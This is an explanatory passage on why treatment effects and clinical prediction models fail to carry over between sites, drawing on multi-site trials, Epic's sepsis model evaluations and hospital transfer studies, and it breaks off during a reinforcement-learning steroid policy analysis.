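In a multi-site experiment, several hospitals, welfare offices or laboratories run nearly the same experiment on different populations, and each randomly assigns its own participants to treatment. The analyst estimates an effect or learns a rule at one site, uses it to predict the result at another, and compares the prediction with the actual result there.

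Randomization rules out confounding at both sites, so a wrong prediction must come from differences in people, differences in setting, or noise. With p and q again standing for the mix of people at the training and target sites, and τ_P and τ_Q for the conditional effects there, the gap between the sites' average effects is

Σ q(x)τ_Q(x) − Σ p(x)τ_P(x) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)]τ_P(x) + Σ q(x)[τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x)]

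The sum containing q(x) − p(x) is the effect of covariate shift. The sum containing τ_Q(x) − τ_P(x) is the effect of conditional shift, which covers both unrecorded differences between people and differences in setting, such as better teachers in a training program. Because of sampling noise, estimates of the two averages would differ even if both sums were zero.

An average effect is the value of treating everyone minus the value of treating nobody. Studies that compare average effects across sites therefore test whether this difference is similar at each site, but not whether a rule that treats only some people would work as well at one site as at another.

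### How much the mix of people explains

*Is it who you are or where you are?* (Lu, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2021) reanalyzes three experiments on welfare-to-work programs from 1988 to 1994. One tested GAIN, the program that Mandal's simulation imitates. The experiments randomly assigned 69,399 people at 59 sites in seven states either to job training or to a group that could not attend it. The main outcomes were employment and earnings two years later. The records include 23 covariates, such as earlier earnings, number of dependent children and high school completion.

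Suppose that at one site, 80% of participants finished high school, and training raises employment by 10 percentage points for them and 2 for everyone else. At another site, 30% finished high school, and the gains are 5 points for them and 1 for everyone else. The average effects are 8.4 and 2.2 points, a gap of 6.2. If the analyst reweights both sites so that half of the participants at each finished high school, the averages become 6 and 3. The sites' different shares of high school graduates cannot explain the remaining gap of 3 points.

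With 23 covariates, estimated density ratios can become extreme. Lu and colleagues instead search directly for weights that bring each site's covariates close to a common target. They divide the estimate's error into three parts: imbalance between treated and untreated participants, imbalance between treated participants and the target, and noise in the outcomes. They allow a little imbalance to reduce the error from noise.

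Liu and colleagues assume that people with the same covariates respond alike at every site, which lets them reweight training records for a new population. Lu and colleagues do not make this assumption. It would have answered the question in advance, because it implies that covariates explain all the true variation between sites.

Differences in covariates explained little of the variation in effects, about 10% by Lu and colleagues' measure. They suspect that features of the sites matter more, though the data cannot separate these from unrecorded traits of the participants, such as motivation. Noise in the estimated effects also makes covariates look less important than they are, unless the analyst removes it. The average site had about 1,200 participants, so with treatment and control groups of equal size, an estimated effect on employment has a standard error of up to 3 percentage points.

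For these programs, reweighting by the recorded covariates would have corrected only a small part of the error from using one site's average effect to predict another's. The same policy may still have been best at many sites, as in the invented example, where training helps every kind of participant at both sites.

### Whether a recorded shift warns of an unrecorded one

*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) uses data from replication projects in which many sites tested the same hypotheses. The data include 680 studies of 25 hypotheses from 65 sites. The researchers used data from one site to construct a 95% prediction interval for the estimate at another, then checked whether the interval contained that estimate.

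Intervals that assumed no shift contained the other site's estimate less than 95% of the time, and adjusting for covariates did not raise that rate to 95%. Intervals that allowed for the worst case contained the estimate often enough but were much wider.

An example with invented numbers shows how an interval calculated by assuming no shift can be too narrow. Two sites each estimate an effect with a standard error of 0.10. If the true effects were equal, the gap between the estimates would have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.10²) ≈ 0.14, so the analyst puts a 95% interval of ±0.28 around the training site's estimate. If the gap between the true effects instead has a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard deviation of the gap between the estimates rises to √(0.14² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.24, and the interval contains the other site's estimate only about 74% of the time. If covariates explain a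 tenth of the variance in the true gap, adjusting for them raises this to about 76%.

Larger experiments make the problem worse because they narrow the interval without bringing the true effects closer together. With standard errors of 0.02, the interval in the example shrinks to ±0.055 and contains the other estimate about 22% of the time.

Jin and colleagues then looked for a way to predict the size of the conditional shift. To compare shifts in quantities with different units, such as age in years and an outcome in points, they standardized each shift, dividing it by a measure of how much the quantity varies between people. On this scale, but not in the original units, the covariate shift between two sites was often an upper bound on the conditional shift.

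They explain the pattern with a model of random shifts. Imagine a population of K equally common kinds of people. At each site, many small and unrelated influences make some kinds slightly more common and others slightly less, so that the density ratio of each kind varies around 1 with variance v. If the variations are independent, the average of any characteristic f changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of roughly

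√(v/K) × SD(f)

where SD(f) is the standard deviation of f between people. The factor √(v/K) is the same for age, income and traits that nobody recorded, so an analyst can estimate it from the covariates and apply it to everything else. Suppose recorded covariates typically differ between two sites by 0.1 standard deviations, and the part of the outcome that they do not predict has a standard deviation of 8 points. The analyst should then expect conditional shift to move the average outcome by about 0.8 points.

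Prediction intervals based on this idea were reliable and narrower than worst-case intervals. Methods for worst-case training leave open how large a shift to allow for when the target population has no recorded outcomes, and this idea offers an answer.

But the sites in replication projects follow a common design, and Jin and colleagues limit their finding to replications of this kind. Such sites differ mostly in incidental ways, which fits a model of many small random influences. Turning frail patients away from a trial, however, is one strong influence on one trait. As in the earlier example of robust and frail patients, the share of frail patients could fall from 50% to 10% while the recorded covariates might hardly change. A hospital that adopts a rule from such a trial therefore cannot assume that its patients will respond similarly just because their covariates are similar.

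### Predicting remission in five schizophrenia trials

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tested whether models that predict patients' outcomes in one trial also work in others. They used five randomized trials that compared antipsychotic drugs with a placebo. Two covered adults with chronic schizophrenia, and the other three covered adults in a first episode, older adults and teenagers. All five used the same symptom scale, and 1,513 patients had scores at the start and after four weeks.

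The models predicted whether a patient would meet a standard definition of remission at four weeks. They used 217 variables, including psychiatric history, blood tests, the treatment received, and combinations of treatment with the other variables. The models were elastic net regressions, which shrink the weights of weak predictors toward zero. The table reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that a model identifies correctly, and is 0.5 for guessing.

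| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from one trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's abstract contrasts high accuracy within the original trial (0.72) with chance performance elsewhere (0.54). Two-thirds of that fall, from 0.72 to 0.60, occurs within the original trial and is optimism, the result of overfitting to the training patients. Differences between the trials account for at most the remaining 0.06.

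Even the 0.60 is probably a little too high, because Chekroud and colleagues tried 400 elastic net settings for each trial, chose the one that did best on held-out patients, and reported its accuracy on those same patients.

A fall from 0.60 to 0.54 would still be serious, because it would remove more than half of the accuracy above chance. The pooled results give some reason to think that differences between the trials contributed to the fall. The separate trials had between 99 and 481 patients, while the pooled training sets had between 1,032 and 1,414. If small samples had been the only problem, the larger training sets should have helped, but the average stayed at 0.54. Alternatively, the 217 variables may carry very little information about remission in any trial, and the 0.60 may be partly luck.

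Some of the trials were too small to distinguish weak prediction from none. Only 24 of the 99 older adults went into remission, so balanced accuracy in that trial has a standard error of about 0.06. A model with a true balanced accuracy of 0.60 would usually fail a test of whether it beats chance.

Balanced accuracy also depends on the cutoff at which a model predicts remission. The remission rate ranged from 24% among older adults to 47% among first-episode patients. A model could rank the patients in a new trial correctly and still score close to 0.5 if nearly all its predictions fell on one side of the cutoff. The cutoff is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chekroud and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted the percentage change in symptoms, which needs no cutoff.

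Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have been too different, that the trials may have lacked the right data, such as patients' social circumstances, or that outcomes may depend on details of how each trial operated. A model trained on a single trial cannot learn how those details affect outcomes, because they are the same for every patient in that trial. The researchers found little sign that models carried over better between similar trials. All three successful pairs consisted of trials of adults, but this pattern did not hold consistently for other definitions of the outcome.

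These results concern predictions of remission, not the effect of the drug. If one trial had a higher remission rate than another, by the same amount with and without the drug, a model trained on the second trial would predict remission badly in the first but could still estimate the drug's benefit correctly.

### Individual effects in two stroke trials

Methods that estimate conditional effects can fail even when they predict outcomes well. *Causal Machine Learning Methods for Estimating Personalised Treatment Effects* (Chen, Aebersold and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 such methods to two large trials of aspirin for acute stroke. The International Stroke Trial enrolled 19,435 patients at 467 hospitals, and the Chinese Acute Stroke Trial enrolled 21,106 patients at 413 hospitals. The researchers trained each method on a random two-thirds of a trial's patients and tested it on the rest.

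One of their measures is the c-for-benefit, an analogue of AUROC for treatment effects. The analyst matches each treated patient with an untreated one who has a similar predicted benefit, and takes the difference between their outcomes as the pair's observed benefit. The c-for-benefit is the chance that, of two pairs with different observed benefits, the one with the larger observed benefit also has the larger predicted benefit. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the results for four of the methods. The outcome is death or dependency, measured at six months in the international trial and at four weeks in the Chinese one.

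| Method | International trial, training | International trial, held out | Chinese trial, training | Chinese trial, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate random forests for treated and untreated | 0.972 | 0.491 | 0.963 | 0.494 |
| Separate logistic regressions | 0.541 | 0.502 | 0.539 | 0.505 |
| Causal forest | 0.593 | 0.507 | 0.569 | 0.504 |
| Bayesian causal forest | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.526 | 0.509 |

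The random forests overfit the most. A random forest averages many decision trees and can nearly reproduce the outcomes of the patients it was trained on. If a treated patient died, the forest trained on treated patients predicts a high risk of death for that patient, while the forest trained on untreated patients predicts a more ordinary risk. Aspirin then appears to have harmed the patient, although it may not have caused the death. The predicted effects match the training outcomes almost perfectly but are useless for other patients.

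None of the 17 methods scored above 0.524 on held-out patients in either trial. Their predictions of outcomes, by contrast, held up well.

Chen and colleagues also trained the methods on each trial and tested them on the other, using early deaths as the outcome. The estimated effects failed again. The trials differed in population, aspirin dose, length of treatment and the period over which deaths were counted, which was 14 days in one and four weeks in the other. Any of these differences could have made a working rule fail. But the methods had already failed on patients from the trial they were trained on, so their failure in the other trial is no evidence that a change of population caused it.

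To show that a policy failed because of its new population, a study must first show that the policy beat simple alternatives, such as treating everyone, on held-out people from the training population, because otherwise it had no advantage to lose. A convincing case would be a rule that does better than giving everyone aspirin among held-out international patients but worse than giving everyone aspirin in China, by more than chance can explain.

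A model that predicts benefit correctly can still score close to 0.5, so the held-out scores do not prove that the methods are poor. Suppose 40% of untreated patients die or become dependent, and aspirin lowers this risk by 10 percentage points in half of the patients and has no effect in the rest. A model that assigned every patient to the correct half would have a c-for-benefit of only about 0.53, because the measure compares pairs of individuals, whose outcomes depend mostly on chance. If aspirin helped everyone equally, no method could score above 0.5.

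Chen and colleagues simulated 20,000 patients whose response to treatment depended on the covariates. Logistic regression methods recovered the individual effects accurately when the model had the right form, while causal forests and separate random forests did poorly. The logistic methods may therefore have failed in the stroke trials because the effect of aspirin varied little with the recorded covariates, or because it varied in a way that their models could not represent.

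### Rules tested at other hospitals in the same trial

Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2023), in *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules?*, applied 22 methods to the International Stroke Trial, training on two-thirds of the hospitals and testing on the rest. They found evidence that there was little variation in aspirin's effect for the methods to learn. Letting the effect vary with the covariates added only 0.7% to a model's predictive information, and the variation was not statistically significant.

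Bouvier and colleagues also estimated the value of each rule, defined as the share of patients alive and independent after six months. At the test hospitals, this was 38.0% with no aspirin and 39.6% with aspirin for everyone. A rule based on separate logistic regressions gave aspirin to 57% of patients and had a value of 38.8%, slightly below that of treating everyone, but the difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure. Rules from two other methods gave aspirin to 11% and 90% of patients, with values of 40.0% and 39.9% respectively. When a drug's effect hardly varies between patients, the choice of method can change who gets the drug with almost no effect on the average outcome.

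Their other trial, CRASH-3, tested tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 9,072 patients with head injuries at 175 hospitals in 29 countries. It gave more scope for a learned rule because earlier analysis had found that the drug's effect varied between patients. At the test hospitals, 80.2% of patients survived without the drug and 81.9% with it. Most of the 22 methods again had a c-for-benefit of about 0.5 or lower. The exceptions were A-learning and the modified covariate method, which scored 0.72. Both are designed specifically to find covariates that change the effect of treatment. Their rules mainly assigned the drug to patients with moderate coma scores and pupils that reacted to light, which Bouvier and colleagues say fits the findings of the original trial.

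Taken at face value, this is a learned rule that carried over to new hospitals, though under the same trial protocol. The size of the reported benefit makes it hard to believe. Among patients whom the rule would treat, survival was about 20 points higher with the drug. Among those it would leave untreated, survival was about 20 points lower with the drug. For these figures to fit the overall gain of 1.7 points, the rule must treat about 54% of patients, which puts its value at

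80.2 + 0.54 × 20 ≈ 91%

The rule would therefore halve deaths compared with giving everyone the drug. For that to be true, the drug would have to kill about one in five of the patients the rule leaves untreated. Bouvier and colleagues also describe the average outcomes under all the rules as almost identical, which does not fit a 9-point advantage.

The same two methods also stood out in the stroke trial, where the test had found no significant variation. Both produced the same rule, which treated half of the patients and had a value of 41.9%, compared with 39.6% for treating everyone. Because the rule was the same, the two results do not independently confirm each other. An error in fitting or scoring the two methods seems more likely than a large benefit that the other 20 methods missed in both trials. Rerunning the analysis would help check for such an error. If the advantage remained,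 a separate trial of tranexamic acid that recorded the same six covariates could test whether the rule still beats treating everyone when the protocol changes too.

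## Clinical tools at hospitals they were not trained on

Many hospitals use prediction tools that a vendor trained on patients elsewhere. Researchers can check such a tool by comparing its scores with what later happened to the hospital's own patients. These checks cover everyone the hospital treats, including people a trial would turn away. But hospitals differ in which tests they order, how they record a diagnosis and how early they start treatment, and researchers differ in what they count as a correct prediction. A tool's measured accuracy can therefore fall at a new hospital even if the patients resemble those in the training data.

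### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and prompt antibiotics and fluids reduce the risk of death. More than half of US hospitals use records software from Epic Systems, which also offers a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic built the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the cutoff that triggers an alert.

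*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them. The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a score cutoff of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the septic patients. About one in eight patients with an alert had sepsis.

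Even fewer alerts could have changed a patient's treatment. Of the septic patients the model flagged, only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so staff would have had to assess 38 patients to find one such patient.

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a cutoff of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. This addresses the complaint about the number of alerts, but changing the cutoff cannot raise the AUROC, which already covers every cutoff. A higher cutoff would also miss at least as many cases. In a later test described by EHRIntelligence, cutoffs of 8 to 10 gave fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and scores reached those cutoffs a median of 68 to 145 minutes after clinicians had first acted on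 a suspected infection.

### Timing, definitions and patient mix

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. Singh thinks this definition matters less to patients, but does not consider Epic's analysis wrong.

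Three later studies show how much such choices can change the AUROC. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, analyzed 77,582 hospitalizations, again at Michigan, and varied only which scores they counted. They first counted every score up to discharge, then only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and finally only those from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all signs that the clinician already suspected sepsis.

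In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model, trained on local records, against different definitions of sepsis. They ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated both versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using one definition throughout.

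| What varied | What stayed the same | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores counted: all, before sepsis criteria, before signs of suspicion | Michigan patients, version 1 | 0.87, 0.62, 0.47 |
| Definition: Medicare quality measure, research standard (Sepsis-3), public health surveillance | Mass General Brigham patients, version 2 | 0.94, 0.89, 0.85 |
| Health system | Sepsis-3 definition, version 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 |

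The first two Michigan AUROCs differ by 0.25 because of timing alone, which is more than the gap between Epic's results and those of the 2021 study. In 85% of the septic hospitalizations, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy comes from decisions doctors had already made.

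The further fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 has more than one cause. Earlier predictions are harder for any model because less information is available. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without data on clinicians' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This suggests that about 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall reflects the harder task and the remaining 0.06 its reliance on clinicians' orders, though having less data may not affect the two models equally.

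The scoring method also gave septic patients far fewer chances to reach a high score. The researchers assigned each hospitalization its highest score before the relevant moment. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours of admission, while half of the others stayed longer than 86 hours. If the scores were random, patients without sepsis would still tend to have higher maximums, and the AUROC would be below 0.5. The figure of 0.62 therefore probably understates how informative a single score is to a doctor at a given moment.

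Researchers would need to test the model on both sets of patients with both methods to find out how much of the original gap comes from the patients. Two of the four results exist: 0.76 to 0.83 for Epic's patients under Epic's method, and 0.63 for Michigan's patients under Michigan's method. If the model also scored about 0.80 on Michigan's patients under Epic's method, patient mix would explain almost none of the gap. Kamran and colleagues' result of 0.87 makes this plausible, but it includes scores from after the onset of sepsis, so it doesn't follow Epic's method either.

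Across the four health systems, however, the AUROC of version 1 varied by 0.19 even with the definition and timing held fixed, about as much as the gap at issue. Differences between hospitals can therefore be large enough to matter, but the evidence does not show how much they mattered in 2021.

The standard definitions may also not give the right moment to predict. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases, and on average they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A warning 4 hours before that moment would count as early in most studies but would come 3 hours later than these clinicians wanted to act. However, people who read a case for a survey on sepsis may suspect it sooner than a busy doctor would. Among the cases it caught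 at the four systems, version 2 reached its cutoff a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment.

### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

Wong and colleagues' results for version 2 show how much hospitals differ even after each has tuned the model to its own records. The table compares the hospitals' cutoffs at 60% sensitivity, where the model catches 60% of septic patients.

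| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cutoff that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients above that cutoff who have sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Michigan and Oregon, whose data came only from large academic hospitals that treat complex cases, had lower AUROCs than the other two systems. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023) found a similar pattern for version 1 across nine hospitals in one network. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These traits tend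 to occur together, and nine hospitals are too few to tell which matters.

A model's AUROC can be lower among sicker patients even when its risk estimates are correct, because patients whose true risks are close together are harder to rank. Sepsis may be hard for any model to predict at a hospital full of cancer patients, many of whom have abnormal blood counts and fevers without sepsis.

The choice of which patients to include has a similar effect. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.92 among people whom the emergency department sent home and 0.75 among those it admitted. The overall figure of 0.89 is much closer to the first because AUROC compares every septic patient with every patient without sepsis. About 74% of the septic patients were admitted through the emergency department, and 70% of the patients without sepsis went home from it. More than half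 of the comparisons therefore pair a septic patient ill enough to be admitted with someone well enough to go home, and such pairs are easy to rank. A study that includes emergency visits will usually report a higher AUROC than one restricted to hospitalized patients, such as the 2021 Michigan study.

Different departments of the same hospital can also be different populations. In *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in the emergency department, compared with 37.7% in intensive care. Part of the difference may come from the number of patients in each department, since an association is less likely to reach significance with fewer patients.

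For a hospital that wants to use the model, the cutoff matters more than the AUROC. A cutoff of 14 caught 60% of septic patients at Michigan, while the cutoff that caught 60% at Emory was 37. Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's cutoff. Each of the four hospitals had tuned its own copy of the model, so the cutoffs reflect differences between the copies as well as between the patients, but either way a hospital cannot simply adopt another hospital's cutoff.

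The published accuracy figures also exclude some septic patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from the first hour for patients without a blood count, and they excluded anyone who met the sepsis criteria in that time. This removed 30% of septic encounters at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory may therefore have a respectable AUROC even though the model gives no usable warning for almost a third of its septic cases.

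Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four systems, but the two differ in both design and local tuning. Nobody tested version 2 without the tuning, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from local data.

Some of Epic's other tools have also done less well than the company reported. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes an analysis by researchers at Northwell Health, who pooled 22 studies covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.70 for unplanned readmission, 0.76 for the need for end-of-life care and 0.79 for a patient's deterioration. The first three were below the ranges that Epic had given. A difference in definitions is less likely to explain the readmission result, because a return to the hospital is much easier to define and date than sepsis. Epic points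 out that most of the studies tested its first-generation models.

### Moves between academic and community hospitals

Sepsis Watch, a model developed at Duke University's hospitals, kept a high AUROC when researchers tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, based on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021.

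The area under the precision-recall curve was between 0.177 and 0.252. This measure averages the share of flagged patients who have sepsis across cutoffs. A score that guessed at random would get a value equal to the share of all patients who have sepsis, so the low values partly reflect how rare sepsis is in an emergency department. They also mean that most alerts would be false at many useful cutoffs, despite the excellent AUROC.

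Summa's figures of more than 0.90 come from emergency departments, where many patients are easy to rule out. Version 2 of Epic's model reached 0.90 and 0.92 at the two systems whose patients mostly had short emergency visits. The gap between Summa's figures and the 0.63 at Michigan is therefore not enough to conclude that one model works well at new hospitals and the other badly. To compare the models fairly, researchers would have to run both on the same patients.

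How well a model transfers may also depend on the direction of the move. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in the hospital within two weeks. It transferred well from academic to community hospitals but not in the opposite direction. For patients aged 65 or older, moving a model trained at community hospitals to academic hospitals lowered the AUROC by 0.05. For younger patients, the same move raised the AUROC by 0.07 but lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.26, so whether performance got worse depends on the measure used.

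The asymmetry may arise because an academic hospital treats ordinary patients as well as rare and complicated ones. Its records therefore include most kinds of patients a community hospital will see, while a community hospital's records may contain few of the complicated cases. The researchers themselves point to nursing home admissions, which are more common at community hospitals, and to differences between urban and suburban areas.

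The Toronto study also examined changes in laboratory testing. Two hospitals replaced their test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a more sensitive one, with no detectable shift. At another hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered tests for BNP, a marker of heart failure, and D-dimer, a marker of blood clots. The model's AUROC then fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease and, after the BNP change, by 0.26 for those with diseases of the nervous system. Chance probably exaggerates these falls, which are among the largest across many diagnostic groups, but they show how a model can deteriorate when only doctors' habits change.

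To detect such shifts without waiting for outcomes, Subasri and colleagues ran the model on old and new patients and tested whether the distribution of its predictions had changed. This test can detect only covariate shift. If patients with the same records became twice as likely to die, the predictions would stay the same and the test would miss the change. It can also raise a false alarm when the mix of patients changes but the model is still accurate.

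Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, and training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at community hospitals. Adding more community data in the final stage of training made the model worse at academic hospitals.

Subasri and colleagues report that retraining the model whenever they detected a shift raised its AUROC by 0.44 during the COVID-19 pandemic. This is the largest reported gain, but it is not believable as printed. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the model without updates would have scored at most 0.56, even if the updated one was perfect. The same kind of model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The updates may well have helped, but we cannot tell from this figure by how much.

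### What local data restore

In a study of nursing home residents, local data could restore only part of the accuracy that models lost when applied to a new population. In *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool*, Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues (2026) applied models trained on US veterans to 843,836 nursing home residents. The models predict whether a person will need help with nine daily activities, such as bathing and walking. Men made up 97% of the veterans but 40% of the nursing home residents, who were also older and more dependent.

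The researchers compared the original models with versions adapted to nursing home data and with models built only from nursing home data. The table shows the average AUROC across the nine activities for the models that do not use a person's earlier assessment.

| Prediction | Veterans, original | Nursing homes, unchanged | Nursing homes, adapted | Nursing homes, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | 0.795 | 0.693 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
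| 3 months ahead | 0.761 | 0.595 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 6 months ahead | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.693 | 0.692 |
| 12 months ahead | 0.725 | 0.592 | 0.683 | 0.682 |

At 12 months, the AUROC drops by 0.133 between the two populations. Adapting the model recovers 0.091 of this, and rebuilding it from scratch does no better. Using the veterans' model therefore doesn't explain the remaining 0.042, which probably arises because outcomes in the new population are harder to predict from these records. For ranking accuracy, the full drop is analogous to a policy's drop in value, and the recoverable 0.091 to its regret.

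Once the researchers had plenty of data from the nursing homes, the veterans' model added nothing further. An inherited model is more useful to an institution with few records. Even small portions of the local data improved accuracy, with smaller gains as the researchers added more, but Ngana and colleagues do not give a minimum amount for other tools.

Performance at the fixed cutoff declined more than the ranking did. The original models' 12-month predictions caught 70% of the veterans who needed help, but only 34% of the nursing home residents who did. The predictions were too low for a more dependent population, so many people who would need help fell below the cutoff. A home that used the cutoff to assign rehabilitation would have missed most of the people it meant to reach. Lowering the cutoff would catch more of them without retraining, but it would not improve the ranking.

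There are two reasons to be cautious about this study. It included only people with assessments in at least three consecutive years, which leaves out many who died or went home sooner. The adapted models that use an earlier assessment also reached an AUROC of about 0.96 for every period, including a year ahead, where the original had scored 0.772 among veterans. Predictions are rarely as accurate for the distant future as for the present, so information about the outcome may have leaked into the predictors. The lower results in the table are therefore a better guide.

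A smaller study suggests that a few thousand patients can be enough to refit a simple model for a new hospital. Quennelle, Malekzadeh-Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Validating predictive models on EHRs data*, tested a score for the risk of complications from heart catheterization in a Paris children's hospital. American researchers had developed the score from 39,725 procedures, and its AUROC fell from 0.752 in their data to 0.642 in Paris. When Quennelle's team refitted the score on 70% of their 2,980 patients, its AUROC on the rest was 0.719, recovering about two-thirds of the loss.

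That estimate is rough because the test group contained only about 63 patients with complications, which gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04. The original loss in performance may also reflect differences in data collection more than differences between French and American children. Trained staff had collected the American data for a registry, while the Paris team extracted theirs automatically from medical records and assumed missing values were normal. Refitting the model can partly compensate for either kind of difference.

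### From alerts to outcomes

Most of these studies measured the accuracy of a model's scores, not what staff did after an alert or whether patients benefited. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model helps patients, because an accurate model can flag only patients whom doctors are already treating, and a less accurate one can still speed up care.

The first version of Epic's model seems to have sped up treatment in one emergency department. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues ran a randomized test there that sent alerts to both doctors and pharmacists. Patients received antibiotics "a little under an hour" sooner, Tarabichi told ContagionLive. This is compatible with the poor results at Michigan, because an alert can prompt a doctor who has already ordered a test to start antibiotics without waiting, even though Kamran and colleagues would count that alert as too late. Becker's Hospital Review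 reports that Epic also cites studies in which its model reduced the odds of death from sepsis by 44%, but comparing death rates before and after a hospital introduces alerts can be misleading.

*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared care at two children's emergency departments before and after they introduced a sepsis alert. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after the alert was introduced, children with sepsis received their first fluids 17 minutes sooner on average and antibiotics 10 minutes sooner, though the antibiotic result was borderline. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6.1% of septic children (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114).

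That difference of 1.4 percentage points has a standard error of about 1.1, so it could easily be due to chance. The share of visits with a sepsis diagnosis also rose, from 0.28% to 0.34%. If the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed children would fall even if no child fared better. Randomly assigning alerts, as Tarabichi's team did, avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone eligible for an alert.

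### Treatment policies learned from intensive-care records

Some researchers train models to recommend treatments, not just score risk. They use reinforcement learning, a set of methods for learning a series of decisions, such as a drug dose for each day. Patient records show the patient's state each day, the dose the doctor chose and eventually the outcome. From these, the algorithm estimates how well patients fare after each dose in each state, then recommends the dose with the highest estimate.

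Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied this approach to steroids, whose benefit in sepsis is disputed. They learned a policy from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and evaluated it on 372 patients in eICU, which covers many US hospitals. Each day for up to a week, the policy uses 17 covariates to choose either no steroids or one of nine dose ranges. The learning method lowers the estimated value of doses that doctors rarely gave in similar states, so that the policy is less likely to choose a dose based on little data.

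No patient received treatment from the policy, so its value had to come from off-policy evaluation. The researchers used a method that fits a function Q(s, a), the expected future reward of giving dose a in state s, so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + 0.99 · Q(s′, π(s′))

where r is the reward that day, s′ is the next day's state and π(s′) is the dose the policy would choose then. In effect, the method joins one patient's day to the later days of other patients in similar states who received the recommended dose.

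The policy's estimated value was 1.94 in the Boston data and 1.82 in the other hospitals, compared with 1.84 and 1.71 for the doctors' decisions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy did better in both. But the doctors' value can be checked without any model, because the doctors' decisions were carried out and the outcomes are known. The stated reward is +1 for a patient who survives and −1 for one who dies. In the Boston data 38.6% died, so the average reward was

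0.614 × 1 − 0.386 × 1 ≈ 0.23

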